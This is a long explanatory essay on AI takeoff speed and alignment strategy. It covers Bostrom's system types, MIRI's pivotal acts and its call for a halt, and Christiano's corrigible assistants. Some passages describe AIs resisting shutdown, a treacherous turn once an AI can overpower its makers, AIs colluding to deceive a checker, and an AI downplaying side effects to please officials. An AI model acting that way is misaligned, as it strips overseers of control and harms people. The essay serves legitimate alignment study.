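A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. The pause helps guard against the system acting indefinitely and gives people a chance to check what it has done. But a genie acts directly on the world, so Bostrom considered it harder to contain than an oracle. If its owners planned to confine it to a sealed laboratory anyway, they might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of having it carry out the work.

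A sovereign pursues long-range objectives without waiting for commands. Isolating it would defeat its purpose, so its safety depends almost entirely on its goals. It can offer protection against its owner, because it can be built so that the owner has no way to redirect it once it is running. Grace points out that a sovereign need not be grand. An AI with an ordinary office job would count, as would the reader if the reader were artificial.

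A tool is software with no goals of its own, such as a route planner. Holden Karnofsky had urged the Singularity Institute to consider this option in 2012. A tool is supposed to avoid the danger of an AI pursuing the wrong goal, but Bostrom doubted that this protection would last. Very powerful software would have to search through a huge number of possible solutions, and might find one that met the specification in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, an evolutionary program had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it turned its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. At much higher levels of ability, the search itself might start to involve planning.

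Bostrom argued that a genie is closer to a sovereign than it looks. A useful genie would have to follow the intention behind a command rather than just its words, so it would need to know a great deal about what people want. A sovereign could be given the goal of doing whatever its makers would have ordered a genie to do. It would then behave much like the genie, and it could ask them when it was unsure. A superintelligent genie might also predict the next command before anyone gave it, and it isn't obvious what people would gain by making it wait. Either system could show them a preview of its plan.

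Bostrom thought that telling a genie to stop works only when the failure is harmless. If the genie has come to treat its current command as its ultimate goal, an order to stop is an obstacle to that goal. A genie whose ultimate goal is to vaccinate everyone may ignore the minister's order to stop, just as a sovereign would.

Bostrom's argument is a good one against relying on obedience, but it doesn't show that people gain nothing by keeping control. A corrigible AI would stop even in the middle of a task, so if anyone could build one, it would be safer than Bostrom's genie in the case he used to dismiss the stop button. His four castes classify systems by how they act rather than by whether they accept correction, so they don't directly compare a sovereign with a corrigible AI.

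Grace questioned the value of human oversight on other grounds. A preview of the future has to leave out nearly everything, and an AI that doesn't know how it is wrong about people's values can't point out the detail they would hate. Oversight is also slow, and closely supervised AIs might lose out to autonomous ones. Because this second problem comes from competition, it should be worst in a world of many systems, which is where people prefer corrigible AI according to the simple explanation.

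### The operator's power and the case for indirect goals

Even a perfect genie, if it were powerful enough to give its operator a decisive advantage, would let one person or a small group do whatever they like, and its obedience would remove the last check on them. An oracle that can explain how to win a war poses the same problem. One reader of *Superintelligence 15* suggested imagining a narcissist in charge, and concluded that an AI should at least be able to refuse a genocidal command.

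A sovereign could offer some protection against misuse by its makers, because they could give it a goal that favours nobody in particular and then have no further say. But they still choose the goal, so a dictator who would misuse a genie could instead build a sovereign devoted to himself. The protection works only if decent or evenly matched people control the project until launch.

Expecting a single winner supports the case for a sovereign, because nobody can restrain the operator of the only genie. If ten countries have comparable genies, each operator has to reckon with the other nine. How long the takeoff lasted makes little difference to this argument.

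Bostrom argued that the makers of a sovereign should specify its goal indirectly. Like Yudkowsky, he expected today's moral beliefs to contain serious errors. Since a superintelligence should be better than people at answering difficult questions, its makers could give it a method for finding the right values and leave it to find them.

Yudkowsky's CEV was Bostrom's main example, but he also considered an AI that does whatever is morally right. This avoids asking whose wishes count, but what is right might be terrible for humanity. If morality required maximizing pleasure, the AI might use the atoms in people's bodies to make something that feels more of it. So Bostrom also discussed having the AI follow humanity's considered wishes as long as its actions were morally permissible. All these options assume that the designers can make the AI pursue what they mean by a phrase such as "morally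 right", which nobody knew how to do.

### Whether Bostrom recommended a sovereign

Bostrom declined to rank oracles and sovereigns. Oracles allow more methods of control, while sovereigns offer some protection against corrupt or foolish operators. At the end of his comparison, he wrote that finding the safest kind of system would take more research, and that the answer might depend on the circumstances in which people used it.

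Readers understandably got a different impression, because the later chapters spend far more time on what a superintelligence should value than on how people could keep correcting it, and indirect goals make most sense for a system that will act on them by itself. Even there, Bostrom suggested that a sovereign's makers might first build an oracle to predict what the sovereign would do, and then decide whether to launch it. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* draws a firmer conclusion from the distinction between genies and sovereigns. It suggests that a genie might be easier to make safe because it can question its user before and during a task.

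The book therefore supports only part of the simple explanation. Bostrom argued explicitly that a fast takeoff would probably produce a single winner, and that the safety problem must therefore be solved before the winner becomes too powerful to correct. He did not conclude that the winner should be a sovereign.

### One company or several

Bostrom's later work is more about institutions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) asked what is distinctive about a world approaching superintelligence and which policy aims should therefore get extra weight.

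In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) then proposed that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and let people around the world buy shares. Foreign governments could invest too, so they would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Bostrom pointed out that nationalising AGI in the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. In the most elaborate version, several countries would hold cryptographic keys to the company's data centres and could jointly shut the centres down if the American government tried to seize the company.

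Bostrom sets out versions of the proposal with one company and with several, and says he is agnostic between them. He thinks competition should be good for customers and progress if AGI is much like other technologies. But if AGI could produce a misaligned superintelligence, the leader may need to pause while its safety team catches up, which is difficult with a rival close behind. In that case a government could license only one project, let it buy its competitors, and restrict their access to chips. In the book, a large lead was mostly a possible result of takeoff, but in this proposal a government might also create one on purpose to allow more time for safety work.

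Speed still matters in this scheme because Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind in a fast takeoff, just as nobody can run a military campaign by issuing regulations. More would then depend on the values and competence of the few people in charge, which is the problem he had found with genies. His answer in 2025 was to bring government closer to the company, perhaps by placing officials inside it. In a preamble to the version that Ben Pace republished on LessWrong that August, Bostrom said he was putting the model forward because it seemed useful to have it worked out for comparison with the alternatives, not out of strong conviction.

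In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models a single launch for simplicity, though he notes in a footnote that the real process may be continuous and spread across many systems. He asks when launching would be best for people alive today, but told a reader in a discussion of the paper that he would not defend this focus on existing people as his overall view. If they can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. Once he allows for safety research, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A single leader could follow that plan alone for as long as its lead lasted, but several competing developers could follow it only if they all paused.

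Bostrom intended open global investment for the period before full superintelligence. He hoped that by the end of that period, decision-makers would have superintelligent advisers to help them design what came next. An adviser is closer to an oracle than to a sovereign, but he did not present this as a change of mind about which kind of AI to build. His reasons for the model, which did not include a slower takeoff, were that it could work on short timelines, used existing property law, and gave powerful people a motive to support it.

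## MIRI's turn to a limited AI and a pivotal act, and then to a halt

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, spent its first years planning to build a sovereign. By 2017 it thought the first very powerful AI should be a limited system that does one large job for its operators. Yudkowsky still expected abrupt and dangerous gains in capability, which suggests that this forecast was not what had made him want a sovereign.

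### When the target changed

The new view appeared first on Arbital, an online reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, dates the site's entry on pivotal acts to 2015 and reports hearing no discussion of the idea until 2020. A participant in a later online debate recalled a deliberate switch of target around 2016, but was not confident of the year. MIRI set out the new view as an organisation in December 2017.

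In Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI, Yudkowsky gave reasons to think a limited AI would be easier to build than a sovereign. A team that wants an AI to cure cancer has to explain what a cure is, and that killing the patients doesn't count. This is difficult, but a team building a sovereign has to convey everything that matters to people. A limited AI also needs only enough intelligence for its task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Yudkowsky thought that building a limited AI instead might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

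He still wanted researchers to think about sovereigns first, listing every problem a sovereign raises and then checking which ones a limited AI avoids, because people who start with the limited AI tend to overlook problems. He also accepted Bostrom's worry that an obedient AI puts no check on its operators, who could be tempted every time they use it.

In the discussion under the entry, Paul Christiano doubted that the limited AI was worth its drawbacks. If people have to supply every medium-term goal, the AI will constantly be waiting for them, so he preferred an AI that predicts what they would say. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might be able to make a burrito with few side effects long before it could predict what people would think of AI burrito-making and its long-term effect on society. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that a sovereign is a lot harder to build. But he allowed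 that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case going on to build a sovereign would add perhaps 1% more. If he had believed that, he would have had little reason to settle for a limited system, however fast he expected takeoff to be.

### What makes an act pivotal

A limited AI is worth building first only if it can do something decisive. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until about 2021, researchers also used "pivotal" for catastrophes. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a pack of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red if good and black if bad. Most cards change nothing, and dealing continues until an ace turns up. A pivotal act changes the pack drastically, for instance from 10% red aces to 90%. A change from 50% to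 51% would be very welcome but isn't pivotal.

Curing cancer or ending a pandemic is not pivotal by this standard, because somebody could still build a hostile superintelligence the following year. Yudkowsky kept the definition strict because he feared that researchers would otherwise justify easy projects by a long chain of possible effects. For example, they might argue that a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment might help the economy, which might keep countries friendlier, which might make an AI arms race less likely.

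In one of his examples of a pivotal act, an AI can design molecular machines but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. Its operators have it build a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Three months would give each copy 2,500 years to work on alignment. The copies might still fail, but they would be working much faster than everyone else. Other possible pivotal acts are to make people far more intelligent or to directly prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence.

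An AI that only outputs machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance would be much safer, but nobody has found a way to save the world with one. Yudkowsky therefore saw designing a limited AI as a search for the right act. The act has to be large enough to be pivotal, and an AI that does it and little else has to be much safer to build.

To stop every hostile superintelligence, the operators would need something close to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, though they would use it only for this purpose. So Yudkowsky was as convinced as before that the leading project could gain enormous power, but he had changed his mind about what the project should do with that power.

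### The 2017 plan

MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity does not yet know what such a future looks like, so it needs a stable period to find out. Someone first has to end the "acute risk period", during which a project might at any time build an AI that causes a catastrophe, because people making irreversible decisions under that pressure will probably get them badly wrong. MIRI thought that ending this period would take some new technology, and that a task-directed AI was the most likely way to develop one soon enough. It argued that developers should give this AI, which it called a "minimal aligned AGI", only the capabilities the job requires.

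MIRI left the alignment of fully autonomous AI to the stable period. In 2004, Yudkowsky had hoped that CEV would give people breathing space, but the 2017 plan requires that breathing space before anyone builds a sovereign.

"Minimal" referred to the AI's abilities, but some readers took it to mean minimal safety work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. He wrote that developers should make safety their top priority and keep the AI's abilities to a minimum, since each further ability is one more thing to align. They should not count on the AI being weak, because it might turn out much more intelligent than they intended, and it should fail safely even then. Bensinger wanted a system that doesn't search for solutions to problems its makers don't want solved. He had much less confidence in one that searches for them and fails only because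 it lacks the hardware.

The plan required the leading project to be far enough ahead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. The project also needed tight security, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good. Bensinger explained that "trustworthy" meant, among other things, that managers without technical knowledge could not interfere if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abandon the project. MIRI knew of no project that met all the conditions. It also expected that developers could not align most kinds of AI after building them without delays of several years. A project with a shorter lead would have to choose an alignable design early, probably before it knew it would be in the lead.

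This was MIRI's account of how things would most plausibly go well, but Bensinger stressed that MIRI was not itself trying to build the AI. Its own work was to help future developers recognise which designs they could understand and align.

A reader complained under Bensinger's post that MIRI had moved from building a sovereign to building a task-directed AI first, and had never explained why. The Arbital entries give reasons for preferring the limited system, but they don't identify a result or event that changed Yudkowsky's mind.

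### One critical try

Yudkowsky made the argument at length in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. MIRI also publishes the essay on its own site, with "pivotal use" in place of "pivotal act". Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought humanity was not on course to manage even that.

Researchers normally learn from failure, but they get no second attempt if they fail to align an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone. They can experiment on weaker systems, but must then hope the lessons hold for a system unlike any they have run. Yudkowsky compared this with the history of neural networks. For decades most networks used a complicated function called the sigmoid, until researchers found that a far simpler one, the ReLU, worked much better. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in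 the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without one, he argued, their first critical attempt would rely on methods that, like the sigmoid, are more complicated and work less well than ones not yet discovered.

They also have a deadline. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the powerful projects all hold back, weaker ones will gain that ability later. He had given a similar figure the year before, in an online debate about alignment with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher. He said then that, in the best case, only a few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years.

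The leader therefore has to use its short lead to stop everyone else. Building a merely harmless AI doesn't help, because the others will still build theirs. Yudkowsky remarked that a sponge would also meet the goal of doing nothing dangerous.

His standard example of a sufficient act was to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, using self-replicating machines too small to see. He used the example to show roughly how much power the AI would need, and did not propose doing it. The machines would have to work in the open world, which makes it needlessly hard to align an AI for the task, and he said he had an easier act in mind that was just as far outside acceptable politics. He also argued that no weak AI could stop every other project, because if ordinary human ability were enough, people could already do it without AI.

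This part of the argument depends much more on a brief lead followed by proliferation than on the speed of takeoff. Suppose AI took ten years to get from human level to being able to kill everyone, and five rivals followed two years behind. That would be far slower than the hours-long takeoff Yudkowsky planned for in 2001, but the leader would still have only two years to act. A leader that somehow stayed fifty years ahead would have no need to hurry, even if takeoff lasted only a week.

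Yudkowsky's view of takeoff had changed to give people some control over when to scale an AI to dangerous levels, which helps to explain the new target. In 2001 he told designers to assume that nobody would be able to shut the AI down. In the conversation with Ngo, the first developers have an AI they could scale up until it destroys the world, and they choose not to. A limited AI is useful only if people can hold it at an intermediate level long enough to give it a job. He still expected dangerous capability to come quickly once somebody scaled the AI up.

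### How much the argument needs a sudden jump

Speed matters more to Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting tests on weaker systems. He thought rapid gains in capability were likely and could defeat many safety measures at about the same time. He cited human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to reproduce, and for a very long time their desires served that end well enough. Then people quickly developed a great deal of technology, including contraception, and their desires no longer served that end as well.

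He had another reason that holds at any takeoff speed. Some dangerous behaviour makes sense for an AI only once it can overpower its makers. A clerk who would steal only if he were sure of getting away with it looks honest until he is in a position to do so, whether he gets there in a week or over twenty years. The same would hold for an AI, so the claim that there is one critical try requires only a threshold beyond which nobody can test.

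A gradual takeoff would still weaken the argument. If each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, the last system people can safely test will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so what they learned from it is more likely to apply. Readers of *AGI Ruin* have tended to treat a sudden jump in capability as part of the argument. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* says that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who has led MIRI, expect a sharp discontinuity at AGI, after which attempts to improve alignment by trial and error will fail. It notes that Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies do not share this view.

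Ngo mostly disagreed about whether an AI capable enough to help would have to be dangerous. He suggested that the pivotal act could be alignment research itself, done by AI faster than people can do it. Yudkowsky replied that this would take more dangerous abilities than designing molecular machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo thought an AI might understand the world much better than people do while being far less inclined to pursue goals in it, because people evolved by trying to survive, whereas developers can train an AI on prediction or mathematics. Yudkowsky compared this to hoping for a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He thought that whatever makes an AI good at hard problems in one field will also make it good at the ones nobody wanted it to solve. If Ngo is right, there is a range of capability in which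 AI is useful for alignment research and not yet dangerous, and people have more than one try even if capability is rising quickly.

### Why Yudkowsky thought neither kind was on course

*AGI Ruin* also compares the two targets. A sovereign of the CEV kind has to want exactly what people would want on reflection, because it will not let people stop it. Yudkowsky thought this far too complicated to teach an AI on the first attempt. A corrigible AI can have imperfect values, but it has to accept correction, which almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. He compared training it to accept shutdown with training a machine that has learned arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The machine may give that answer throughout training and then drop it when it meets new problems. MIRI's researchers had also failed to solve the off-switch problem described earlier.

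Yudkowsky judged building a corrigible AI less hopeless than building a sovereign one, "but still lethally unworkable". He also warned that people make alignment look easy by switching between the two approaches. Someone might say that the AI's values need not be perfect because we can always correct it, and later that it doesn't matter if the AI resists correction because its values are good.

Both objections are judgements about what people know how to build, and they would hold even if takeoff lasted years, as long as people got only one attempt at the first dangerous system. They explain MIRI's change of target better than any change in its forecasts does, because a sovereign and a limited AI would face the same takeoff.

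Yudkowsky did not expect rivalry between AIs to help either. He thought twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because they could reason reliably about one another's code and people could not. For example, if one AI designs molecular machines and a second checks the designs on humanity's behalf, the designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to agree. In his view, then, a multipolar world would not remove the need to align the AIs themselves.

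### Critch's objection

MIRI's plan needed somebody to intend a pivotal act well before they could carry one out, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch thought the intention alone would do harm. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, imagined a laboratory that plans to burn everyone else's GPUs. Other laboratories would fear that it was going to destroy the world by mistake, and would rush to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The laboratory would also have to recruit people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

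Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act, and he took this as a reason for no single actor to attempt one. He thought humanity could still make the same large change through what he called a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do a part. His example was an "immune system" against rogue AI, made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that disable suspect computers with electromagnetic pulses. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the parts, nobody would have to change the whole world at once. Critch considered this process safer and more practical to aim for, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

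Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder because it was vague. Other readers added that a false alarm might set off a device in another country, and that software that can recognise a rogue AI has to be complicated, so the rogue AI could probably hack it.

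These are good objections to the immune system, but Critch offered it only as a simplified example, and his point about fear does not depend on it. A laboratory that plans to disable its rivals affects their behavior years before it has the AI to carry out the plan. If the rivals respond by speeding up, they shorten the lead that Yudkowsky's whole argument relies on.

Another criticism was that the idea of a pivotal act is itself misleading. One researcher pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to the next, rather than by a single heroic intervention. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but most of what keeps power stations safe is more routine. He also expected developers to want alignment for commercial reasons, since an AI that does what its users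 want is a better product.

Bensinger answered that AGI destroys the world by default, and that the world would not move smoothly from 2022 to a good future unless somebody deliberately took a major step. He thought people could learn little about something so new from the history of other complicated systems. His strongest claim was that humanity would die unless it used some novel technology to keep AGI from proliferating. The comparison with a power station is fair only if people can survive the first serious failure and repair the layer of protection that let it through. Critics who trust in layered protection therefore have to reject the premise that humanity gets only one critical try, and most of them do reject it.

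### Other targets for the same takeoff

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, noted that critics of pivotal acts usually picture a slow takeoff with many projects. She asked what a considerate project should do if takeoff is sudden, one project can win, and nobody has set up a trustworthy international project.

She answered with a list of public commitments. The project would promise that nobody would have cause to regret supporting it, or failing to oppose it. It would obey the law on Earth, except where breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. It would share cures for diseases, pay compensation for economic disruption, and build colonies in space for people who want to live in a utopia.

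An AI that has to find good plans within such promises must understand human values much better than one that destroys chips on command. Kosoy accepted this because, on her theory of alignment, a full sovereign is easier to align than a system that is superhuman at designing molecular machines but confined to that task. So she and Yudkowsky could picture the same sudden takeoff with a single winner and still choose different targets, because they disagree about which kind of AI people can build.

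A critic asked how anyone could know beforehand that the world is like this, and worried about plans that help slightly if takeoff is sudden but do enormous damage if it isn't. Kosoy replied that the evidence about takeoff was far from conclusive in either direction. She would, however, have to know that her AI was aligned, and for this she wanted a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had been confirmed by experiment. Wei Dai had earlier asked MIRI how a small team could ever become confident enough in its own theories, and that question applies to her plan too.

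Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues instead for making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Such an AI would still do useful work, because carrying out its overseers' requests is part of being corrigible. If the AI has no other goal for corrigibility to restrain, it may have nothing to unlearn like the false sum in Yudkowsky's example. Harms also hopes that developers need only get close on the first attempt, because a nearly corrigible AI might remain safe long enough for people to test it and fix its flaws, perhaps with its help.

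One critic doubted that testing would reveal the faults. People training an AI to be corrigible have to judge which behaviour is corrigible, and nobody understands corrigibility very well. A capable AI will learn to predict their mistaken judgements, so its behaviour will look right when the same people test it. This problem hardly arises with mathematical proofs, where mistakes are easy to detect. Harms thought the main dispute was whether repeated correction can repair a partly corrigible AI. He had discussed the idea with Yudkowsky and Soares, who were confident that it wouldn't work, but he said he had yet to hear their actual reasons. He did not want anyone to build such an AI yet without a better theoretical foundation, even if the political will existed.

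Takeoff speed affects this dispute mainly by determining how many rounds of testing there is time for. If the critic is right, rounds after the first would not help.

### From a pivotal act to an international halt

In December 2020 Soares reported that MIRI had made limited progress on the research it began in 2017, which sought new foundations for AI that people could align. Senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach, and MIRI was looking for another plan. Little of this research was public. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, explained that the organisation had begun years earlier to keep its research private by default, for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence.

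In 2023 MIRI made policy its first priority, seeking an international agreement among major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people know far more and can make such systems safe. Its second priority was to explain the danger to a wide audience. Research came third, because MIRI doubted that technical work would succeed in time.

The halt replaces the middle of the 2017 plan. MIRI still wanted to end the acute risk period before anybody made permanent decisions about the future, but it now hoped that governments would do so by agreement, without an AI to develop the technology for them. Yudkowsky had allowed for a halt in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that holding back only delays the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. Arbital had listed a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case,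 almost important enough to count as a pivotal act.

Some of the older candidates were still under discussion. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* questioned whether cooperation was the best use of further effort, and asked whether people worried about AI should work on mind uploading or other ways of enhancing human thought. A halt could be combined with enhancement, since it would give slower methods time to work.

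Critch's objection is weaker against a treaty than against a secret plan to burn GPUs. Governments that negotiate openly give one another less reason to fear a sudden attack, and an agreement among many states is close to what he meant by a pivotal process. But Yudkowsky's questions to Critch now apply to MIRI, because somebody has to inspect the world's computing centres and decide what to do about a country that refuses.

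Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's claim covers even a careful project that is in the lead. Under the 2017 plan, it mattered a great deal which project was ahead and by how much. But if nobody can align a superintelligence with anything like present methods, a longer lead helps a project only if it uses the extra time to wait.

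MIRI's case for a halt does not formally require a fast takeoff. The introduction to its edition of *AGI Ruin* traces the danger to three things: an intelligent system can have any goal, people do not know how to give it the right one, and most goals give it a reason to seize resources and get rid of anyone in the way. All three could be true of an AI that took twenty years to surpass humanity. Rapid gains in capability come up only later, as one of more than thirty difficulties.

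Takeoff speed matters more for when the halt has to start. In a takeoff lasting decades, governments could let development continue, watch for serious accidents, and negotiate after seeing some. MIRI wants them to agree before a disaster happens, which is much easier to justify if the first unmistakable evidence might come only days or months before it is too late to act.

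## Paul Christiano: gradual takeoff and assistants that can be corrected

At first sight, Paul Christiano fits the simple explanation better than anyone discussed so far. He expects a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, and he wants AI assistants that people can keep correcting. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, worked on alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021).

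### A "slow" takeoff that is still fast

In 2018 Christiano proposed distinguishing slow from fast takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. As AI Impacts quotes him, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expected a similar pattern earlier on, with output doubling in eight years before it ever doubled in two.

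Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. At 3% a year, which is closer to what people are used to, doubling takes about 23 years. So even a slow takeoff involves faster world growth than any government has ever had to manage.

The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the years before the first one-year doubling look like this:

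| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

The economy almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in a single year. This takeoff still counts as slow, though only just. Growth in year 2 is no higher than some countries achieve today, yet the world is unrecognisable three years later. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the takeoff would count as fast.

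Christiano thought the real disagreement was about the world *before* anyone builds very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the economy already. He thought believers in a fast takeoff pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. He thought this pattern had held very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

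The best counterargument Christiano knew of was that chimps have brains much like ours, yet groups of humans outcompete them completely. He replied that evolution never selected chimps for their ability to do science, while developers will select every generation of AI for usefulness. He wasn't certain of his forecast, and later gave about a 30% chance to a takeoff that is fast by his own measure and 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined.

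Output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed because it depends on how quickly people adopt a technology as well as on what the technology can do. Kokotajlo objected that humanity could lose control of its future well before growth accelerates, and that most of the danger lies in such scenarios. If AI improved continuously but reached superintelligence before firms had reorganised around earlier systems, takeoff would still count as fast when measured by output.

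### Why gradual progress favours correction

Suppose the health ministry from the earlier example faces four outbreaks and uses a more capable AI in each one than in the last. The first AI learns that officials like good news, so it plays down a vaccine's side effects. It does this clumsily, and a doctor notices. Engineers then have a chance to understand the fault before anyone builds a system that could hide side effects well.

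The ministry can also use each AI to check the next. Christiano's scheme for this, iterated distillation and amplification, alternates between two steps. In the amplification step, a person works with several copies of the current AI so that she can judge proposals she couldn't judge alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI, for example to imitate what she and her helpers do together. She then works with copies of the new AI, and the two steps repeat. If each new AI is only slightly more capable than the last, she and her helpers are never far behind the AI they are judging.

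The assistant doesn't need perfect values for this to work, as long as it lets people repair it. Christiano said corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction". *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes him as saying that a corrigible agent "prefers to build other agents that share the overseer's preferences", even if it does not yet share them perfectly itself. An assistant with a rough idea of what the minister wants can still work out that she would like its successor to have a better one. This gives it a reason to accept improvements from her, which a sovereign with only a rough idea of what is good would lack.

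Finally, no single project has to save the world. Christiano thought that an AI that was to the final system what a chimp is to a human would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in 2018. But he expected it to arrive in a world already full of slightly weaker systems, whose owners could use them for defence, research and inspecting other people's AI. The pivotal act that MIRI was looking for would then be unnecessary, or many people would already have done parts of it.

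Takeoff speed matters a good deal to whether the world is full of comparable systems. It matters less to the claim about a basin of attraction, which concerns what a corrigible agent would want. Speed affects that claim only by limiting how many repairs people have time to make.

### What Christiano means by "corrigible"

Christiano's corrigible assistant differs slightly from the one MIRI had in mind. It tries to satisfy its user's short-term preferences. Most people want to stay in control of their machines, so one of those preferences is that the assistant be corrigible. By "preferences" Christiano meant what the user would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say at the time.

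Wei Dai, who had earlier objected to the Singularity Institute's plan, pointed out to Christiano that this could conflict with MIRI's aim that somebody always be able to press the off switch. If Christiano's assistant concludes that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it will resist her attempt to turn it off. Christiano answered that "shutting down" and "remaining in control" also have to mean what the user would take them to mean on reflection. He thought that if a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people decided not to be corrigible, we should expect it to be right on average.

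In the pandemic example, Christiano's assistant would nearly always stop when the minister told it to, since ministers nearly always want to be obeyed. But it would stop because of its own judgement about what she really wants. CEV relies on a similar judgement about humanity as a whole and the far future, so a sovereign differs from this kind of assistant partly in scope. Relying on the assistant's judgement also means that it could fail to stop when people most need it to, because an AI that has misunderstood its user may also be wrong about whether she wants to switch it off.

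### A world of many competitors

A correctable assistant might be safe but still be outcompeted. If other people release AI systems that pursue their own goals without waiting for anyone's approval, those systems could gradually gather most of the world's resources. In 2019 Christiano set out the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is meant to explain why this need not happen.

The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it too, and both players would be sure to win, which is impossible. Christiano assumes that people with comparable resources and aligned AI of their own could likewise adopt a strategy similar to any that an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future.

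For example, suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of people hold 1% each. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, none of them should fall behind, and people should keep about 99% of the influence.

A gradual takeoff fits well with assistants that have no overall theory of what is good. In the short term, money, security and knowledge are useful for nearly any goal, so the assistant can help its owner acquire them and let her decide later how to use them. Christiano gave "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" as an example of the kind of preference he had in mind.

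He also described many ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that people might be unable to align an AI as capable as the unaligned one, and so could not follow its plans. Some people care little about the long term, so they will spend what they have and leave a larger share to an AI that saves. Christiano thought this might reduce humanity's influence once without changing the overall picture. He worried more about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and about developers who never try to solve alignment even after others know how.

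Dai thought there was a deeper conflict, because people make many mistakes in pursuing their own goals. An assistant that respects those mistakes will do worse than an AI that simply plans well, especially if unaligned AIs are around to exploit those mistakes. Dai suspected Christiano of using "short-term preferences" in a narrow sense (such as wanting an appointment scheduled for Tuesday) when he argued that his assistants were safe, and in a much broader sense when he argued that they could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow versions were only components for training, and that the system people finally used would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources were worth having. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it relies more on the assistant's judgement of what its owner would want on reflection, which is what worried Dai about the off switch.

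### If takeoff lasted six months

Many of these steps would survive in a weaker form if AI went from human level to far beyond it in six months.

Weaker systems could still reveal the faults of stronger ones, because this depends on how similar successive systems are. But somebody has to understand and repair each fault. If that takes three weeks, a six-month takeoff allows eight rounds of correction, compared with about 170 in a ten-year takeoff. Having each generation help oversee the next would work better in a fast takeoff, since the helpers also get faster as they improve. However, people would need to rely on them sooner, with less of a track record to judge them by.

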